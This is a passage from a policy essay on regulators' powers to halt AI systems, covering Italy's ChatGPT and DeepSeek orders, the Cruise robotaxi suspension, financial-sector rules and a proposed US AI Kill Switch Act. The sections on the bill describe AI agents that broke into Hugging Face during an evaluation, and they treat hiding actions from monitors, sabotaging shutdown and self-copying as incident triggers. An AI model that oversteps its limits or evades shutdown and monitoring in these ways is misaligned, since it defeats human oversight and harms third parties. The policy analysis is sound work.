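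The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose work crosses EU borders answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the 2023 order, and Ireland's authority recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. Judge Damiana Colla held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead authority, no matter when the breaches took place (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

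The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so three years after the block no court had ruled on the complaints behind it. OpenAI had not asked the court to review the 2023 order, which the Garante issued when the company had no recognised EU base and any national authority could act. Under the ruling, a company can change its regulator partway through a case by opening an office in another country. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

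Under Article 66 of the GDPR, any national authority can still take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months when people's rights urgently need protection. The Garante could therefore stop ChatGPT in Italy for longer than it did in 2023, but Ireland's authority would normally decide on a lasting ban.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 the Garante used its emergency power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become very popular that month. It had asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

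OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and negotiated within a week, but a company that denies the regulator's authority has much less reason to negotiate. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which prevented new downloads but didn't disable copies already on people's phones. The Garante also could not switch off DeepSeek's website.

DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, and a regulator cannot reach copies that people have downloaded. Those copies send no data to DeepSeek, though, so the order still covered the part of the service that created the privacy risk.

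### A privacy regulator with power over a whole service

The Garante's order against ChatGPT was a much poorer match for the risk it addressed. It cut off people who never typed anything sensitive, such as a student asking about physics. The model still contained personal data about Italians and remained available elsewhere, and Italians who used a VPN still sent their conversations to OpenAI. Ordering OpenAI to stop training on Italian users' chats and to check users' ages would have directly addressed two of the complaints while leaving ChatGPT running.

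The Garante also had little reason to count what users lost. Its job is to protect personal data, so in the earlier rule it was responsible for *p* and *H* but not for *C*. The complaint about users' losses came from the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, who said that young people and companies were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. The GDPR does require measures to be proportionate, but the Garante had neither a study of these losses nor the staff to produce one quickly.

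*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the block a flawed effort by officials who overlooked how the technology works. That is a fair criticism of the remedy, but it underrates the pressure the block created. Within a month, OpenAI made changes that it had not made in the four months before. The Garante might have got the same changes by sending its conditions on 30 March with a deadline and the threat of a fine, and blocking the service only if OpenAI missed the deadline. It has since used a milder measure, responding to complaints about deepfakes with a warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026).

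The Garante followed better procedure than the US Commerce Department. It acted just as abruptly, but it announced its grounds the next day, its board had to confirm the order, and it gave OpenAI a public list of conditions for returning. It also had clear legal authority and could halt a service during an investigation, a power the AI Act does not give the Commission over models. But it could use that power only to protect personal data. It would have had no grounds to stop a chatbot that helped a user plan a cyberattack but handled users' data properly.

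## California's suspension of Cruise robotaxis and the limits of sector regulators

A sector regulator oversees one industry, such as road transport, medicine or banking. Some can stop an AI system by withdrawing its permission to operate. On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and the driverless service never returned to the city. Sector regulators would find it much harder to stop a general-purpose model that runs inside banks, hospitals and power companies, because each controls only its own industry's use of the model.

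### The collision and what the DMV heard about it

Cruise needed permits from two state bodies. The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services. The CPUC's first driverless taxi permit, issued in June 2022, covered 30 cars on selected streets between 10 pm and 6 am. In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC let Cruise expand on 10 August 2023. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

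On the evening of 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her at about 18 mph. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay still after others. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly recorded a side impact, which made the car pull over.

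Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video and had intended to show it without describing it, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback. They did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it to the regulators.

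### The suspension and the agencies involved

The DMV issued two orders on 24 October, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the commercial service gave two grounds: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The testing order added that the same fault might affect test cars. Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel.

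The orders took effect at once. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the commercial permit, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days, but a request would not pause the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could apply to get its permits back once it had satisfied the DMV that it had corrected the faults.

Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At a hypothetical million miles a month, that would mean one every ten months to eight years. The estimate is weak evidence that stopping every car was too severe, because it was Cruise's own, came after the suspension and covered a single known fault. The DMV relied on Cruise for evidence, so when Cruise left out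 the worst part of the collision, the DMV had good reason to raise its estimate of the danger, *p* in the earlier rule.

The DMV's order also removed Cruise's authority to carry passengers, because the CPUC's permit depended on the DMV's. The commission could still suspend Cruise itself even if the DMV lifted its order (CPUC, *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*, 2023), but it chose a fine instead. Cruise had withheld the full account for 15 days, and in June 2024 it agreed to pay the maximum fine of $7,500 a day, or $112,500 in total (Claims Journal, 2024).

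The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that can investigate vehicle defects and order recalls, has no power over California's permits. On 16 October it opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, and in early November Cruise voluntarily recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The recall was a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. A court or regulator would have struggled to get such a precise remedy from Cruise in the first days, when nobody outside the company knew which part of the software had failed.

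GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The suspension clearly hurt Cruise, but it is unclear whether the company would have survived without it.

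### What California has changed since

In 2023 the main formal choice for California's DMV was whether to suspend a permit or leave it in place. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that August, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under rules that took effect from April 2026, the DMV can order such a cut. Its *Order to Adopt* also lets it limit the area, hours or weather in which the cars operate, or require a driver on board.

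The new rules also make it harder to suspend a permit immediately over the cars' performance. This now requires an "imminent hazard", where previously it was enough that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". Most other grounds require 30 days' notice. Misrepresenting safety information still allows immediate suspension, so the DMV could act just as quickly today against a company in Cruise's position.

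Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority. The DMV can also demand video and technical records, and suspend a company that fails to answer. The DMV's difficulty in October 2023 was finding out what had happened, so these powers address it better than a tougher penalty would.

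The rules still leave a gap. They require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage if the company has kept it.

Emergency officials can clear the cars from an area without deciding whether the whole service is safe. They can close the area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

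### Why Cruise was easy to stop

Cruise needed a permit for the activity that caused the harm, so the DMV didn't have to argue that it had jurisdiction. Commerce would have had to do so for ordinary users of Fable 5. The cars were also visible, and police could impound any that kept driving.

Cruise or GM owned every vehicle, so the recall involved no dealers or private owners. If Cruise had sold its software to 50 taxi companies, the DMV would have needed to find out whose cars had the fault.

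The danger involved only road safety. A department that already investigates road collisions can judge whether a car should move when somebody is trapped under it, but would have much more difficulty judging whether the same software gave bad financial advice.

Few people depended on Cruise's robotaxis. Passengers could take an ordinary taxi, a bus or a car from Waymo, a competitor that kept its permits. The suspension mostly harmed Cruise and its staff. The DMV could therefore justify a long suspension on limited evidence, which would be harder for a regulator whose order would close a hospital department.

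### What the FDA and bank supervisors can stop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, after which the FDA may order a recall. The agency seldom needs this power because most companies recall faulty devices voluntarily.

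But software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing disease. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a program for reading scans is making a device, but the developer that sells the same model for any kind of work generally isn't. In 2016 Congress also excluded software for hospital administration, so the FDA probably has no power over the clinic's letter-drafting tool in the earlier example.

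If the FDA stops the scan-reading program, the model stays available to everyone else, including doctors who paste patients' notes into an ordinary chatbot. The agency's manufacturing rules also generally put duties on the maker of the finished device. The FDA's practical influence over the model's developer comes through that maker, which can ask for changes or switch suppliers.

Bank supervisors can look more deeply into how a bank uses a model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or other harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The agencies asked banks to have independent staff check each model, including purchased models, and to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable.

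A general-purpose model doesn't fit this approach well. The guidance concerned methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can test a credit formula against past loans, but it can't check everything a chatbot might say, and the developer of a hosted model can change the model. The guidance also doesn't bind banks as a regulation does.

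Bank supervisors can still order a bank to end an unsafe practice, and in serious cases the order takes effect immediately. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks. That law might apply to an AI developer, but Congress wrote it with clerical and bookkeeping work in mind. Even then, an order would cover only services to banks, so hospitals could keep using the same model.

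### When EU supervisors can make a bank suspend a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers companies that provide financial firms with digital services such as cloud computing, including suppliers on which much of the EU's financial system depends. An AI model that a bank uses through an API would normally count as such a service.

Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate the critical suppliers. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important the firms using it are, whether those firms use it for critical work and how easily they could replace it. They also count indirect use, such as when a bank's software company relies on another company's model.

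One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €270,000 a day. The overseer cannot impose this penalty merely because the supplier rejects a recommendation.

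The power to suspend belongs to the authorities that supervise the banks. Under Article 42, the process is as follows:

1. The authority tells its banks about the risks in the recommendations, and the banks must take them into account.
2. If a bank doesn't deal with those risks adequately, the authority warns it that a decision may follow within 60 days unless it has suitable contractual arrangements.
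3. As a last resort, the authority can make the bank suspend its use of the service, wholly or partly, until the supplier has dealt with the risks. It can also make the bank end the contract where necessary.

Before deciding whether to order a suspension under Article 42, the authority must consider how serious the risk is, how long it has lasted and whether the suspension would endanger the bank's operations. It must also give the bank enough time to move its work elsewhere. The Garante had little reason to consider this kind of disruption when it blocked ChatGPT.

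If the supplier and the bank each use their 60 days, a suspension takes about four months, plus the time needed for the inspection beforehand and the move to another supplier. Like the AI Act's procedure for models, that may suit faults that build slowly, such as poor backup systems, but not an attack in progress. Supervisors can act faster if the bank itself is breaking DORA, for example by relying on a supplier for critical work without an exit plan, because they can order the bank to stop that practice. In both cases the order binds the bank, so the supplier can keep serving its other customers.

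The EU's first list of critical suppliers, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore has a supplier under EU oversight, but a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic may not. The overseer could examine how Amazon hosts the model, but would learn much less about how Anthropic trained it. The authorities must update the list every year, and could add a developer if enough banks came to rely on its models for critical work.

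### The UK's more direct power

The UK's regime for "critical third parties" lets regulators give orders directly to companies that supply financial firms. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the supplier, demand information and direct it to do or not do something. If it breaks their requirements, they can restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms.

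These powers are more useful in an emergency than DORA's because the regulators do not have to persuade each bank to act. They are also riskier, because if regulators prohibited a supplier's services without a transition period, every bank that relied on them would lose them at the same time, which could damage the financial system the ban was meant to protect.

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the regulators cannot use their powers until the Treasury designates a company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. Designation would still cover only the services a developer provides to the financial sector.

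### One fault in five sectors

Suppose an American developer updates a hosted model, and the new version sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document. The error is too rare for the developer's tests to catch. Five organisations in California use products built on the model.

| Where the fault appears | What goes wrong | Who can order a stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
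| Bank | A payment that staff had not approved appears as approved | A bank supervisor can order the bank to stop using the tool | The tool at other banks, unless their supervisors act too |
| Hospital | A scan-reading program reports bleeding where there is none | The FDA can stop distribution of the program and have hospitals told to stop using it | Other medical products built on the model |
| Power company | An instruction not to switch on a line loses its "not" | Grid reliability regulators can order the company to correct the practice | The model at companies outside their rules |
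| Robotaxi company | Remote staff read that a road is clear when it isn't | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit | The company's cars in other states |
| Law firm | A contract summary reverses a clause | No sector regulator has a clear power over the tool | The tool, until the firm drops it |

Each regulator first has to work out that the model is at fault. The FDA might blame the company that made the scan-reading program, and the DMV might blame the remote staff. The bank has no duty to tell the FDA about a payment error, and the law firm may tell nobody. The five small groups of reports therefore look unrelated, though together they would point to an update on a particular date.

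The quickest remedy is for the developer to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. That would fix all five products if the old version still worked with them. If the developer disputed the fault, no sector regulator in the table could get the model switched off for everyone, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. In Europe, the Commission could ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

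Some of the harm could not be undone, because the bank may already have sent the payment and engineers may already have switched on the line. No one could recall downloaded copies of an open model either, although each regulator could still forbid their use in its own sector.

### The case for a single authority and the case against

A single authority could collect reports from all five sectors, test the model once and deal with one developer. Without one, each regulator needs its own AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive. The authority would also cover uses that have no regulator, such as the law firm's. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a central power of this kind.

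Speed is a weaker argument for a shutdown authority. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, probably before any government body could have established the cause. Many organisations needed days to repair their machines, and an authority would have done little for them. An authority would help most when a developer refuses to act or doesn't know about a fault.

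The strongest objection to having a central official decide for every user at once is that the harm from stopping differs from one use to the next. The law firm can read its contracts in full, but a power company that has moved its planning onto the model may be unable to manage without it during a storm. The bank's supervisor knows whether the bank has a fallback and can give it time to switch. A central official would have to take the time to ask every sector regulator, or guess. A wrong guess would also do more damage than a mistake by the DMV about Cruise, which would have harmed one taxi company and its customers.

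The Cruise case gives evidence both for and against merging regulators. California's CPUC and DMV had overlapping powers over the same cars, and the CPUC let the service expand ten weeks before the DMV stopped it, which seems a good reason to merge them. But the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. A single regulator that had seen only Cruise's shortened account might have taken much longer to find out.

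A central body could collect incident reports and test models while sector regulators kept control over use in their own industries. Each would do the work it has the information for, and one regulator's mistake would stay within its sector. Somebody would still need legal power over the developer when, as in the example, the fault lies in the model and the developer won't fix it. That power could be narrow, such as an order to restore an earlier version, so the five organisations would have a working product while the developer and the authority argued about the new one.

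## The AI Kill Switch Act and its Californian and British counterparts

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In November a report for California's governor proposed a similar power for the state. In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers shut down data centres.

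Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They also cited the June order that took Fable 5 offline, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. In an article arguing for the bill, Lieu called that order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill should therefore deal with both events better than existing law did, but as drafted it would probably not have authorised an order over Fable 5, and it is doubtful that it would have authorised one over Hugging Face.

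### Which companies the bill covers

Lieu's office published a draft of the bill dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced it (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced version of the bill, H.R. 9917, and matches the draft on which companies are covered, the deadlines for rules and reports, the exclusion of tests and the penalties. It does not describe the appeal procedure, so that part could have changed after the draft.

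The draft applies to an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it:

- runs such a system, or a product that includes one;
- offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

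These tests could cover a cloud host or a large software company as well as the developer. Amazon, for example, might be covered for the Claude models it sells through its cloud. But the bill would not cover a new laboratory with a very capable model and no sales, and it probably would not cover a company that only publishes its model's weights for download. The draft also exempts systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

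The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect American networks. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after, CISA would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system. It would consider the burden on small businesses, how capable the systems are and how companies release their weights. CISA could therefore close some of these gaps without new legislation.

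### What a company would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies that host their own models can already do most of this. The requirement would matter more for agents, which can keep running on a customer's machines or start further processes elsewhere.

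CISA would also have to consider a graduated approach, with measures matched to the severity of the risk. The draft lists slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version would have been the best remedy for the faulty update in the five-sector example. But CISA would only have to consider these measures, so it could write rules that require only the ability to switch everything off. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

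The agency would publish voluntary shutdown standards 180 days after the bill became law, three months after the binding rules were due. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown systems before they had any official guidance.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

1. Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
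2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Humans lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own model weights.

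Only the second kind has a threshold for harm. An agent that hid one failed step from a monitoring program would meet the third definition, and an agent that ignored an instruction while booking a flight might meet the fourth. Widely used agents probably do such things often. The Secretary's response must be "proportionate", which should prevent a shutdown over a flight booking, but officials who wanted to issue some kind of order would usually have grounds for one.

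The list is also too narrow, because it covers only incidents that have already happened. If CISA learned that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not use the emergency power until somebody had died or the model had done something else on the list. Lieu and Moran's press release described a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, as PYMNTS reported, but the draft's emergency power is narrower. The words "credible risk" appear only in the provision on what companies should be able to do.

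In the earlier rule, a system's past conduct is often good evidence about *p*, the probability that it will cause harm, but a test can also show that *p* is high. Every kind of covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. There is a good reason for excluding test results, since developers would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But a rule that protected developers from penalties for what they found, while still letting officials act on it, would preserve the incentive to test.

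### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to look for advanced ways of breaking into systems. Broadband Breakfast points to the bill's testing exclusion and notes that OpenAI used an unreleased model, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others.

The government could respond that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. It could also point out that the unreleased model had worked alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test that went wrong.

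One could also dispute whether the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI certainly did not intend an attack on another company. But if "goal" means the task OpenAI set, Thierer has a point, and a judge might have to decide which meaning applies before upholding an order.

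Even a clear power would have come too late to stop this attack. Hugging Face reported the breach a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A company must report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but OpenAI couldn't have reported its part before discovering it. The power would have been more useful after the disclosure if OpenAI had refused to pause its research, but OpenAI paused without an order.

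### The order and the penalties for defying it

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CAISI is part of Commerce, so its test results could inform the decision. But neither official has to agree, and the draft does not require a written technical finding.

A company that receives an order must also, as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and the records of what the system did, notify users and operators where practicable of how the order might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by an audit or an inspection of the company's premises. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence for investigators and makes it possible to bring the system back.

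The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and what it required. Commerce had no such duty in June. However, the draft sets no deadline for this report and does not require DHS to publish it. The draft also exempts the information that companies submit from public-records laws, so customers might never see the evidence behind an order that stopped their work.

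The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for breaking those on emergency orders. DHS must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty. It must also consider whether the company acted in good faith and whether the company itself disclosed the breach.

The maximum penalty of $20 million is not overwhelming for the largest developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, or about $129 million a day, which is more than six times the penalty. A company convinced that DHS was wrong could afford to defy an order for some weeks. The Secretary's power to ask the Attorney General to sue is a stronger threat, because a company that then disobeyed a judge's order would be in contempt of court. A lawsuit takes longer than a letter from Commerce, which Anthropic obeyed within hours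 because breaking export rules can be a crime.

### The appeal

A company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider it, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and a failure to reply counts as a refusal. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days after it is issued. The draft does not expressly require the company to ask the Secretary to reconsider first.

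Treating silence as refusal helps the company in one way, since the Secretary can't hold up a court case by never replying. But it also lets the Secretary keep an AI system offline without answering the company's arguments. It would be better for an order to lapse if the Secretary failed to reply with reasons. The government could still act at once, but it would have to justify a longer shutdown within about a week.

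The draft sets no deadline for the court. The judges could suspend an order under the usual test for a stay, which gives heavy weight to the government's claims about danger. The same court took 30 days to refuse Anthropic a stay in the Pentagon case. A company would probably have to negotiate with DHS in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Commerce.

The draft gives an express right to appeal only to the company that receives the order, and it offers no compensation. A hospital or software business that loses the system might still sue DHS under the Administrative Procedure Act, and would avoid the export-control exemption that Legion LegalTech faced. But the government could cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders because Congress had provided a review procedure for milk handlers and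 left consumers out. If Lieu wants customers to have a hearing, the bill should expressly provide one.

The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting a system. A company that repaired the fault on the tenth day would be too late to petition, and the Secretary would have no duty to review the repair. The Secretary could lift the order at any time, but on whatever terms DHS chose to negotiate.

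### Fable 5 under the House bill

Anthropic would probably have qualified as a covered company in June 2026, since it sold access to very expensive models and had earned far more than $500 million from them. However, the draft counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, the bill would never cover a new model in the year of its launch. Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025 because Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. A court would probably read the phrase to mean all of a company's covered systems, but CISA should settle this in its rules.

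The larger obstacle is that none of the listed incidents had happened. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had sabotaged a shutdown, and there were no known deaths or damage. The model had not hidden anything from its monitors or altered its own restrictions, since the researchers had got round them from outside. The researchers' work also looks like structured testing. The White House's reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would not have been enough either, unless the group's use had led to one of the listed incidents.

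The bill would therefore not have authorised the June order that Lieu uses to argue for it. It also does not amend the export laws, so Commerce could send the same letter again. If Lieu and Moran want the bill to replace such a blunt measure, they would need to add a power to act on a serious threat before harm occurs, and limit the use of export controls for the same purpose.

Suppose the draft had included such a power, and the Secretary had used it when Commerce's letter arrived, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic would have had 48 hours, until early Sunday evening, to petition. If it had used all that time, the Secretary would have answered or let the deadline pass by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce actually lifted its controls. Anthropic could have gone to the D.C. Circuit as late as 11 August, but if the court had moved at the pace it did in the Pentagon case, it would not have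 ruled on a stay before Fable 5 came back. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the real order, would have had no right to use this procedure, and neither would Amazon, Google or Microsoft if the order had named only Anthropic.

The bill would still have let the Secretary order Anthropic to disable Fable 5's cybersecurity functions or slow the service down, without having to distinguish Americans from foreigners. Most customers could then have kept using the model for everything else.

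### California's proposal

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, has changed his position on AI shutdowns. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of the bill (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He then named four experts to advise on the work, including the design of a "kill switch" (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)).

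The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, that companies undergo independent testing from training to release, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

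*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives the fullest account of how California's shutdown would work. The developer would have to contain a dangerous system as soon as it discovered the fault. The state would step in only if the danger were grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer could not or would not act. A shutdown order would stay in force during any court challenge, as under the House draft.

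| | House draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After a listed incident has occurred | When a catastrophic threat is imminent and the developer has failed or refused to act |
| What companies must be able to stop | Answers to users, access and the whole system | Training, agents and access, in coordination with cloud companies |
| Who checks the mechanism | DHS, after an order | Independent testers, at regular intervals |
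| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Effect of an appeal | The order stays in force | The order stays in force |

California's version would deal better with what happened in 2026. It covers training, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in September, and officials would not have to wait for harm. Regular tests are also more useful than a check after an order, because a company may find out that a switch doesn't work only by trying it. The tests would examine whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

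Those tests are reliable only if the testers are honest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which they hope will hire them again, CalMatters reported. The report therefore suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence.

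Letting the developer act first makes sense because it usually has the best information and can stop the system fastest. But the condition that it has "failed" is harder to apply when the developer and the government disagree about the danger. In June Anthropic kept Fable 5 running because it thought the government had misunderstood the evidence, and officials called that a refusal. California would also have treated it as a refusal if it accepted the officials' view of the threat, so the condition would not have protected a company that had judged the danger correctly.

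Both proposals also rely on judgments they do not fully define. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, criticizes California's "emergency" and another federal proposal's "serious and immediate danger" for the same reason. No definition could list every danger in advance, but the state could publish the kinds of evidence it would accept, such as a reproducible test by an independent auditor, and name the official who decides.

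### Britain's data-centre amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the UK's cyber security rules to large data centres and let ministers direct the companies it regulates to act on national security grounds. The proposed amendment would also let ministers shut down data centres. The order would go to the owner of the building, who may know little about which models its customers run.

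A power over buildings would let ministers stop a downloaded copy of an open model running in a British data centre without help from the developer, who has no control over the copy. The American proposals mostly don't cover such copies. California's report accepts that models already on independent servers are hard to disable, as Al Bayan noted.

The power would be poorly suited to a hosted American model. Developers can serve British users from other countries, so closing a data centre in Britain might leave the model running while cutting off hospitals and shops that had nothing to do with the model. In the earlier rule, *C* would be very large and the harm prevented might be small. The amendment would be easier to defend if it let ministers order an operator to disconnect one customer or one group of chips, with closure of the whole site as a last resort.

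### Objections and replies

A criminal or foreign state that forged a shutdown order, or took over the shutdown mechanism, could cut off every business that relied on the model. The House draft limits this danger because DHS could not shut a model down itself. It would send the order to the company, whose staff could check that it was real before acting. California's approach would involve more people, since cloud companies would take part and auditors would regularly test the mechanism, and each test could cause an accidental outage. But a developer that hosts a model can already switch it off, so the risk exists without any law. The rules could reduce it by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by keeping the mechanism off the public internet.

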